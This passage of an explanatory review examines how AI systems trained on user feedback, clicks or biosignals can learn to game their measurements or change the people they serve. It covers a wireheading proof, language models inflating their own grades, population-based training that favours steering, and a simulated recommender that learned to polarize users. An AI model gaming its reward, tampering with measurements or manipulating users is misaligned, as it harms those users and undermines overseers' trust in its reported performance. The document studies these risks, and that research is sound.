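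These scores come from people whose data the classifier had already seen in training. On new people, it did about as well as chance. Adding a fifth of each new person's data to the training set raised the average score from about 0.49 to 0.55 for two levels, and from about 0.29 to 0.41 for three. The researchers did not train any other system on these signals, and they leave a real-time loop for future work.

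It is also unclear what the classifier detected. The researchers labelled each moment by the quality of the play and did not ask whether the viewer approved. A crash might change the brain signal because the viewer disapproves or because the screen has become more interesting. Some participants said watching the lander and Flappy Bird was "boring". A system trained on this signal might learn to be exciting to watch.

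*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a live loop. Ten people each judged 130 generated images while wearing an EEG cap. The best decoder distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied responses with 80.68 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent by chance. The researchers had removed trials in which people changed their minds, which probably made the task easier.

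Zhang and colleagues then ran the loop in a study with five people. A participant looks at an image, and the decoder estimates whether she is satisfied. If she seems dissatisfied, a language model rewrites the prompt and the image generator tries again, up to five times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images that participants called satisfactory rose from 65 to 92 per cent. But the study compared the final images only with the first attempts, so rewriting the prompt without EEG might have helped as much.

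The system used the EEG signal only to decide whether to try again, and no model learned from it. The system therefore had little opportunity to learn to change the viewer, but repeated attempts can still end with a bad image that the decoder wrongly accepts. Suppose the decoder wrongly accepts 20 per cent of bad images and its errors are independent. If the viewer dislikes five images in a row, the chance that the decoder accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The reported success rates avoid this problem because they are based on people's own verdicts.

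Donoso would go further and train general-purpose AI models partly on brain data. The proposal, from January 2026, has no participants or accuracy figures. It adds a brain signal B to the usual method of training on human ratings, so that the model maximises the average of

r + αB − β log(π/π_ref).

Here r is a score learned from people's stated preferences, and B comes from brain activity linked to how much someone values an answer. The last term penalises the new model, π, for moving too far from an earlier one, π_ref. The numbers α and β set the weight of each part. The brain signal could come from a scan or from a second model that predicts what a scan would show.

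Donoso sees an advantage in involuntary brain responses because they may be more objective than ratings. This seems doubtful as a general rule. A reader may enjoy a flattering answer but, on reflection, give it a low rating. If her brain signal reflects the enjoyment, adding it to the reward would partly cancel her considered judgement. Donoso proposes using the signal alongside ratings and training the model before release, without a live feedback loop. But the proposal also mentions that later systems might monitor users' brain reactions to particular answers, which would create such a loop.

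### A reward with no live user to influence

In an older experiment by McDuff and Kapoor, four people each drove a simulated car around a maze for about 20 minutes while a sensor recorded the pulse in one finger. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse wave from the driver's view, so it could estimate the reading without a person present. Its typical error was 0.10 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. It predicted a smaller wave, a sign of more stress, when the car came close to walls or turned in tight spaces.

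They then trained a self-driving car in the same simulator with

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size.

The task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal. The car did best with λ around 0.25, learning faster and crashing less than with the task reward alone. With λ at 0, the reward depended only on the predicted pulse, and the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

The car could not calm the drivers or get them used to danger, because they were no longer present and a network predicted their pulse from the view of the road. The car's actions affected the predicted pulse only by changing that view. The car could still have found views that the network mistook for safe ones, which would have changed the reading without affecting anyone.

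The prediction can go out of date, as it can for a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. It worked well for the car partly because the danger of hitting a wall doesn't change over time.

### When controlling the measurement wins

A system that can control its own measurement may have no reason to do its task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) gives a formal condition under which this happens. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward.

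Rewards in their proof run from 0 to 1, and the proof makes three assumptions:

- Some action that manipulates the measurement always brings the full reward of 1.
- Honest work never brings more than an expected reward r_task, which is below 1.
- The manipulating action is available in every state.

A system that manipulates at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it instead does one step of honest work and then continues as well as possible, it earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The first total is larger by at least 1 − r_task, which is always positive, so manipulation earns more whatever the discount factor.

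The proof does not apply to the earlier office example, where no route earned the full 100 points a day. But a careless rule for missing data could change that, and can matter more than the quality of the sensor. Suppose the assistant can switch off the wristband to save its battery, and the software records a missing reading as zero stress. The assistant can then earn 100 points on any day. Even the improved workload fix earned only 85, so switching off the wristband earns more over any horizon.

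Africa and Ting tested the idea on language models that graded their own work, with no user and no sensor. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news. In one version, the model's reward was the grade it gave itself. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality.

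Llama showed the clearest effect on summaries. When its own grade was the reward, it gave itself nearly full marks while its measured quality was about 0.05 out of 1. With outside rewards alone, quality was about 0.20. Its grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward, and by 0.55 when they didn't. Much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, but the reward made it considerably worse. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right.

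These models could write down a high grade. The office assistant has to act on a wristband or a person, which is usually harder and less certain. The experiment therefore supports the general argument about control of a measurement, but it provides little evidence about how often a system would manipulate a biosignal. The models inflated grades most on summaries, where quality is hardest to assess. This may be relevant because feelings are also hard to assess.

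### Self-reports as a check

One safeguard is to ask users how they feel. In Argasiński's study, people's own ratings showed distress that the sensors missed. Argasiński recommends brief self-reports as one source of feedback for adaptive systems. Self-reports work best before the system has influenced how people describe themselves.

*Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, published on Research Communities by Springer Nature, explains that a system's estimate of someone's feelings can change the feelings themselves, how the person understands and expresses them, and how institutions treat that person. Any of these changes can make later evidence agree with the estimate. Suppose the assistant tells the accountant for three months that she is tired and never mentions that she might be angry about her workload. If she then writes "tired" on a questionnaire, the assistant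 may have been right, or she may have picked up its word for what she feels.

Agreement between a reading and a later self-report cannot settle whether the reading was right, because the system can influence what happens in between. A system that correctly predicts someone will withdraw from other people and then helps her avoid it will look wrong, while one that makes the same prediction and steers her towards staying at home will look accurate. This argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often either happens.

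Self-reports can still be useful if researchers plan for this influence. They could compute the stress estimate for some workers without showing it to them or letting the assistant act on it, and compare those workers with the accountant. An interviewer who has never seen the estimates could question all of them. A new questionnaire alone would not be enough, because the accountant would answer it using the descriptions of herself that she had learned from the assistant.

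## When a learning system finds and follows the incentive

A system may never learn to change its user even when doing so would increase its reward, because what it learns also depends on the training method. Krueger and colleagues tested this on very small problems and found that adding one common training technique could make a well-behaved system lower its present score to make its own future data easier.

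"Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. For example, a news site's recommendations might make its readers more interested in crime stories. A crash-prediction program that learned from summer data also faces a shift when the roads are snowy, but that shift is not auto-induced, because it would have snowed anyway.

### Present, revealed and pursued

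Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks would score better if hard-to-predict readers left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. If training only compares each prediction with the click that follows, the recommender gets no credit when a hard-to-predict reader leaves, so training doesn't reveal the incentive. A different training method might give it that credit, but the recommender still might not pursue the incentive, either because it is hard to work out which articles drive people away or because better predictions improve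 its score more.

This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A system that doesn't steer its users may have a training method that hides the incentive to do so, or it may need more training to find it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", which are problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. A learner fails a test if, instead of doing the intended task, it gives up some of its present score for easier conditions later.

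### Predicting two random numbers

In the supervised learning test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers and loses points according to the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. The first number always has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of σ² in one hidden state and is exactly zero in the other. If the learner guesses above 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero in the next round.

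A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected error and removes σ² from the next round's. If σ² is larger than 0.25, a learner that keeps guessing this way does better over many rounds, although each guess is a bad prediction.

Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts the guesses after each round using only that round's error, and a guess of 0.5 increases that error on average.

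Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. Every T rounds, the procedure ranks the learners by their error in the last of those rounds, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happened to guess above 0.5 could rank well, because its other number had become easy to predict, and the procedure would then copy it. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the test. Large populations are more likely to contain such a learner, and short intervals give the procedure more chances to copy it.

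### Playing against one's own past

In the reinforcement learning test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | +½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. But the researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner is supposed to maximise only its present reward, and it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating counts as failure because it gives up present reward to increase the learner's future reward, as making a user easier to please would.

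A plain RL method with no outer layer of selection learned to defect. With population-based training, large populations and short intervals, learners often cooperated.

They did so even when the procedure ranked them after every round, which is surprising because each ranking then covered only one reward. Krueger and colleagues explain that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector tends to earn −½. A cooperator that switches to defecting gets its extra half point only once. Ranking learners on a single round can therefore select for habitual cooperation, which earns more reward over many rounds.

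Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments that separated this effect from the effect of a longer time span. In one, they replaced population-based training with an outer layer that maximised total reward over the last T rounds. This produced cooperation only when T was greater than one, so a longer span can also reveal the incentive.

The other experiment used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings. With a discount factor of zero, the estimate is the average reward that has followed the action. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But the learner usually repeats its previous move, so each action's average comes mostly from rounds that followed the same action. In 10 of 30 runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07 and the learner mostly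 kept cooperating.

The Q-learning failures occurred only when the researchers gave the learner an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this set-up, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often learners would behave otherwise in practice.

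Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy after every round, so the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. This brought cooperation close to its level under plain training, and every Q-learning run passed. The remedy worked less well when there were ten learners, ranked after every round. Cooperation then still reached 20 per cent.

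### A simulated news site

The same researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and more loyal types arrive more often. A small neural network predicts what she will click and chooses the article for the top position. Afterwards, readers of her type become more interested in that kind of article. Their loyalty also changes in proportion to how much the top article interested them.

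Krueger and colleagues ran this experiment 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. They used 20 recommenders and ranked them on accuracy every ten steps. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and it made the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

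Higher accuracy alone might make a recommender change its readers more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change than the others, while at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders could make use of the incentive.

The simulation shows that a training method can increase how much readers change while the performance measure stays the same, but this held only when all types of reader were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. This result is not evidence that real recommenders change people, because the simulation's designers built that influence in, and the plain recommenders changed their readers too.

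Context swapping had little effect on how much readers changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this problem, because the copies of the site diverge and the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. Rotating software assistants among office workers would probably have the same problem, since the workers differ from the start.

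### What a longer horizon changes

Krueger and colleagues treat short-sightedness as the safe outcome in their tests. Other researchers have given examples of harmful influence by systems that look only one step ahead, and some have suggested that a longer horizon can remove certain incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 steps to change someone's mind, a system that trains in 10-step episodes cannot do it during training, so it cannot learn that doing so increases its reward.

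A longer horizon can also make influence worth its cost. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob starts out disliking them, so the first one earns a reward of −100, while leaving him alone would earn 10. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. From then on, each further conspiracy theory earns 100 and leaving him alone earns −100, though it also returns him to his original state. Of the eight objectives the researchers compare, the one that matters here scores each moment by Bob's opinion at that moment. The totals are then:

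| Horizon | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | **10** | −100 |
| 2 steps | **20** | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | **100** |
| 10 steps | 100 | **800** |

The system does best by leaving Bob alone over one or two steps and by converting him over any longer period. If he disliked the first conspiracy theory more, converting him would just take more steps to become the better choice. Even if showing him that theory earned −1,000, converting him would be better over 13 steps or more, because he objects once and rewards the system at every later step.

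The third effect works in the opposite direction, since planning over a longer horizon can account for harms that a short one misses. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. A system with a one-step horizon shows clickbait to any user who still trusts it, while a system that always plans at least two steps ahead shows that user news. The researchers report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

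However, if the system plans for a fixed period, its best plan is to show news until the last step and then show clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust comes after the period ends.

These effects can combine so that influence earns more reward than doing nothing only over a middle range of horizons. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. The total from influence is lower than the total from doing nothing through step five (4 against 5), higher from step six (10 against 6) through step fifteen (19 against 15), and lower again from step sixteen (15 against 16). A developer who tested only very short and very long horizons would miss the problem. Lengthening the horizon to remove one kind of influence, such as clickbait, can also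 introduce another, such as encouraging addiction.

### When influence must eventually win

In Theorem 1, Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and that each action in a given situation has only one possible result. The person has two possible states of mind, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after the change. The system can cause this change by taking a particular action in a situation it can reach, and the change is irreversible.

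Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step, in the very long run, when the system follows policy π from situation s with the person in state θ. Let s₀ be the situation at the start and s₁ the situation just after the change. The theorem's condition is that, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes the person. In words, the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it ever could from the person as she was. If so, every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough.

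The proof relies on the system needing only a limited number of steps to bring about the change, so its loss in those steps is fixed however long it continues. Afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average, so over a long enough period the total gain exceeds that loss.

Bob's case doesn't quite meet the assumptions, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone. If his conversion were permanent, the system would earn 100 per step from the new Bob and 10 from the old one, and the theorem would apply. Real people change by degrees and sometimes change back, so the theorem is better treated as evidence of a general tendency than as a prediction about any product. It also doesn't establish how long is long enough. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, it proves that the incentive is present, but not that training would reveal it by leading a learner to discover the policy.

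### Short-sighted systems that retrain

A system that picks one action at a time can still come to behave as if it planned far ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that predicts a long-term result for each item, such as how long the user will keep watching in that session, and shows the item with the highest prediction. The company records what happens, retrains the predictor on the new data and repeats the process.

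Each new predictor estimates how well the current policy does over the long term, and choosing the option with the highest prediction then improves on that policy. Alternating these two steps is a standard RL method called policy iteration. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges to the policy that long-horizon RL would have found. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the recommender's effective horizon is the longest horizon among the measures it optimises. They add that the effect may be weaker because good predictions are hard to obtain, users change for other reasons, and real platforms filter and reorder recommendations.

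Retraining also makes a system's accuracy harder to interpret. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a point where the model correctly predicts the outcomes that its own predictions help to produce. A model at that point may be accurate because it has learned about people or because people have changed to fit its predictions. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the first "learning" and the second "steering".

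Testing the model on its existing users may not tell the two apart. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample come to fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. A stress model could then look accurate on the workers it has been advising but fail on new ones.

### Soothing now and changing people later

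None of these results comes from a system that measures feelings, so applying them to affect is an inference. Carroll and colleagues' analysis does fit feelings in one respect. A wristband measures the accountant's state at the time, so her present self always determines the office assistant's reward, as Bob's does for his system.

An assistant with a horizon of one step can probably still learn to soothe or distract her. Music that calms her before the next reading brings its full reward within the step, so the incentive remains even with a discount factor of zero. *Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, similarly argues that training on users' immediate preferences favours replies that feel supportive in the moment, often by agreeing with the user, even when they lead to worse results later.

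Lasting change in the person is less likely to raise the score within one step. In the office example, teaching the accountant indifference lost points at first and overtook the alternatives only later, so a short-sighted assistant would have no incentive to begin. It might still change her by accident. For example, an assistant that soothes her every day for a year may leave her less able to calm herself, even though this long-term effect had no influence on its training.

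The length of a step matters as much as the number of steps. If the company rewards the assistant once a month based on her average stress, one step is long enough for her attitudes to shift. The same is true if the company trains a model to predict next month's stress after each action and keeps retraining it on new data.

A company could also create an outer layer of selection without thinking of it as training. Suppose it runs 20 versions of a short-sighted assistant and, every quarter, replaces the four whose users seem most stressed with copies of the four whose users seem calmest. This closely resembles population-based training. If one version happened to make people indifferent to their work, it would look successful and the company would copy it. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent selection to get high failure rates, so 20 versions and four rounds a year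 might not be enough. But the company would be judging each assistant on three months of influence, which is plenty of time to change someone.

Some researchers want longer horizons for good reasons. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticises current RL for language models for counting people's immediate preferences and ignoring how those preferences may deteriorate over time. It proposes using users' responses to measure effects such as loss of skill, and feeding the results back into training. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) already uses predictions of several user behaviours at different horizons, and can penalise the model for some of the predicted behaviours.

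Such measures could reveal the harm in constant soothing, much as a longer time horizon reveals the harm in clickbait. They would also give the system an incentive to influence whatever they record. If the office assistant lost points whenever the accountant wrote that she relied on it too much, it could avoid the penalty by making her more independent or by persuading her that relying on it was normal.

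## Evidence from recommender systems

In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, readers changed fastest when recommenders competed to be copied, which is not how companies usually train them. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead trained a single recommender with a standard RL algorithm, and it learned to make simulated users more partisan so that they would click more later. Experiments with real people have found that a feed can change its readers, but they cannot show why a platform's system picked the posts it did.

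### A recommender that learned to polarize

The simulated recommender shows a user 30 articles, one at a time. It picks each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns one point if she clicks. For each type of source, its state records how many articles it has shown so far and how many she has clicked. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts about 97 per cent as much as a click on the first.

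There are five users, and each starts with a fixed chance of clicking on an article from each source:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender never observes these probabilities. They change only when a left-wing or right-wing user receives an article from the opposing side, which multiplies her chance of clicking on articles from her own side by a random factor that averages more than 1. A centrist's probabilities stay fixed whatever the recommender shows her. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the chance of a click at 0.75, because a user who clicked on everything from her own side would be unrealistic.

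A rough calculation shows how polarizing a user can increase clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. A recommender that shows the strong left user only left-wing articles gets an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it shows her seven right-wing articles first, those get only 0.7 clicks on average, but they raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the cap of 0.75. The remaining 23 articles then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

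Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with basic, tabular Q-learning. Large platforms are more likely to use a version with neural networks. The researchers chose the simpler method because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering would yield more reward.

They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, its recommendations followed a sequence:

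1. **Profiling.** For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and her clicks revealed which kind of user she was.
2. **Polarizing.** In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them.
3. **Serving.** In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which she was now more likely to click on.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist received articles that matched her initial tastes, so the recommender had learned to show unwelcome articles only to users whose tastes this would change. It followed the same sequence with four users who were not in its training data, including one on the extreme left who began with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing articles.

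Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple baseline that recommends ten articles at random and then always recommends the source with the highest click rate so far. It earned nearly as much reward as the trained recommender, without any strategy for changing the user. They find this worrying because training still converged on polarization each time they repeated it. However, about three of the baseline's ten random articles come from the side the user opposes, so it also polarizes her a little by accident. Its score therefore doesn't measure how much reward a recommender would earn if it didn't change her views.

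Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, and they agree that their model of polarization is greatly simplified. They defend the design by saying that they wanted to test whether a standard algorithm would exploit such an effect if it existed, and that they based the effect on research in which seeing many opposing views made people more partisan.

This defence of the experiment seems fair, because the reward counted only clicks and nobody told the recommender that users could change. But the result depends on an effect that is uncertain in real people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, note that large field experiments with feeds have found both increases and decreases in polarization when people see more from the other party. Kasirzadeh and Evans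 acknowledge that the simulation reveals less about how tampering would appear on a real platform, which has more sources, longer histories and users who change for other reasons.

### Three claims about real platforms

People who worry about recommender systems often make three claims at once:

- Recommendations change people.
- Ranking by engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, changes people in a particular direction, for example towards hostility.
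- The system learned to change people because doing so increased its reward.

All three claims are true in the simulation, but each needs different evidence on a real platform. Researchers can test whether recommendations change people by randomly assigning users different feeds. To find out whether engagement ranking pushes people in some direction, they need to compare it with an otherwise similar ranking that isn't based on engagement. To find out what a system learned and why, they need to examine its training.

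### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people in the final sample, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

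The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Effects in bold were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
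| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

An index of all the political attitudes rose by 0.12 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) when the algorithm was on. That would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile, which is a small change for one person but could matter across a platform with millions of users.

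Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change, possibly because users still followed the accounts they had found through it. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and that the share of posts from conservative accounts then rose by 9 percentage points even in their chronological feeds. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure.

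The experiment provides good evidence that a feed can change political opinions, but weaker evidence about engagement ranking in general. Posts in the algorithmic feed were more popular, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. But the algorithmic feed also showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists, and 34 per cent of its political posts were conservative, compared with 31 per cent in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects may depend on the period and on the platform owner's preferences. The effect on engagement may also depend on the period. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would increase engagement in about a third of months.

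### Ranking for something other than engagement

Researchers can also study the direction of influence by replacing a platform's ranking with one that favours different posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this for six months around the 2024 US election. Its 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some kept the normal ranking, and the rest received one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured posts showing compassion or reasoning and moved insults and outrage down the feed. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

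The main outcome was affective polarization, which means liking one's own party and disliking the other. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between the two ratings by about 1.5 degrees and lowered the broader polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations. The estimated effect on the index was a reduction for all five alternatives, but it was significant only for the two described above, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

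These results suggest that the platforms' usual rankings leave people slightly more hostile to the other party than some alternatives would. They don't establish that ranking by engagement is the reason, because some of the alternatives added or replaced posts as well as reordering them. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their normal feeds on their phones, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

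In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users, who had three days of normal use followed by seven days of altered feeds. The researchers changed only the exposure to political posts that a language model identified as expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. In one group they moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91 per cent. In another they added more of them. Feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees when people saw fewer such posts and cooled by 2.5 degrees when they saw more. *Science* published a later version of this work in 2025.

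*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests engagement ranking more directly, in a controlled experiment. A personalized ranking that rewarded engagement made the audience more polarized and increased consumption of ideologically extreme content. This is better evidence about the effect of the ranking rule than a comparison between two complete feeds, but it concerns the joint effect of rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking. People can also consume more extreme content without becoming more extreme themselves.

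### When recommendations change viewing but not attitudes

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between what people watch and what they think. The researchers built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations. In the balanced version, two recommendations took the same side as the last video and two took the other. In the slanted version, three took the same side. People watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes in total.

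The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. Attitudes barely changed, even though the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The few significant effects on policy attitudes included shifts, in one experiment, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video. A fourth experiment assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and found little sign that this radicalised them.

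Liu and colleagues point out that they could not test the effects of months of viewing, or of any viewing on a small group of unusually susceptible people. A system with a long horizon could benefit from steering viewers too slowly for the change to appear in 23 minutes. The study still counts against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise most viewers.

Longer experiments have found null results too. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes similar null results from reducing posts by like-minded sources and from reducing reshared posts. If Gauthier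 and colleagues are right that an algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off, we can't tell from the chronological-feed result whether Meta's algorithms had influenced people earlier.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Recommendations can also change what people say they like, and earlier experiments show how hard this is to interpret. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011), 206 people watched the same episode of a comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most had seen a number that they believed was a recommender's prediction of their rating, but the researchers had set it at 1.5 or 4.5.

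People who saw the low number before watching gave the episode an average of 2.78, and those who saw the high number gave it 3.48. People who saw no number gave it 3.22. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

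In a second experiment, with 197 people, a working recommender made real predictions, and the researchers raised or lowered some of them by 1.5 points. Ratings again moved in the direction of the altered prediction. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or taken from the prediction shifted the rating by about 0.35 points. The researchers' later article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), calls viewers' preference ratings "malleable".

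In the first experiment, some participants saw the number after the comedy episode had finished, and the effect on their ratings was about as large. The number cannot have changed how much they enjoyed the episode as they watched it, so at least for these people, the recommender seems to have changed their ratings rather than their enjoyment. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* similarly treats anchoring as a distortion that contaminates the data recommenders learn from.

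This distortion can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have rated a joke 3, but the recommender predicts 4 and shows her the prediction. If the 0.35 figure applies to her, she rates it 3.35, and the recorded error falls from 1 to 0.65 even though the recommender has learned nothing about her taste. The office assistant would also look more accurate if the accountant called herself "tired" because it had kept telling her she was.

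### How far the field evidence goes

There is good evidence that recommendations change people, although the effects on attitudes are usually small and sometimes absent. Effects on behaviour are easier to find. In a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, for instance, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found that recommending films increased how often people watched them by more than exposure alone could explain.

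There is some evidence that existing rankings push people in a particular direction, but the direction varies. X's algorithm made users' political views more conservative without affecting hostility between the parties. The alternative rankings reduced hostility on average, but they were not designed to change anyone's policy views. These results don't support a general rule that engagement ranking makes people more extreme.

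None of the field experiments tests whether a system learned to change people because doing so was rewarded. The changes in X users could be a side effect of promoting whatever attracts likes. Switching users to the algorithm also increased engagement, but the experiment cannot show how much of that increase, if any, came from changed opinions rather than from the appeal of the posts themselves.

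Stray and colleagues found that the alternative rankings reduced polarization but increased active time on X by an average of 0.32 minutes a day. The rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. The X result fits poorly with the idea that X's system polarizes users to keep them on the site. It is only weak evidence against learned steering on X, because the alternatives changed many other things about the feed and X may optimise for something other than time.

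A direct test would require a platform's cooperation. Researchers could train one recommender to maximise a user's clicks over several months and another to maximise only her next click. They could then check whether the first recommender gives up early clicks to show posts that change her, as the simulated recommender did. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that experimenting on real users would raise ethical questions, and suggest more realistic simulations as a next step.

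### Scoring feelings instead of clicks

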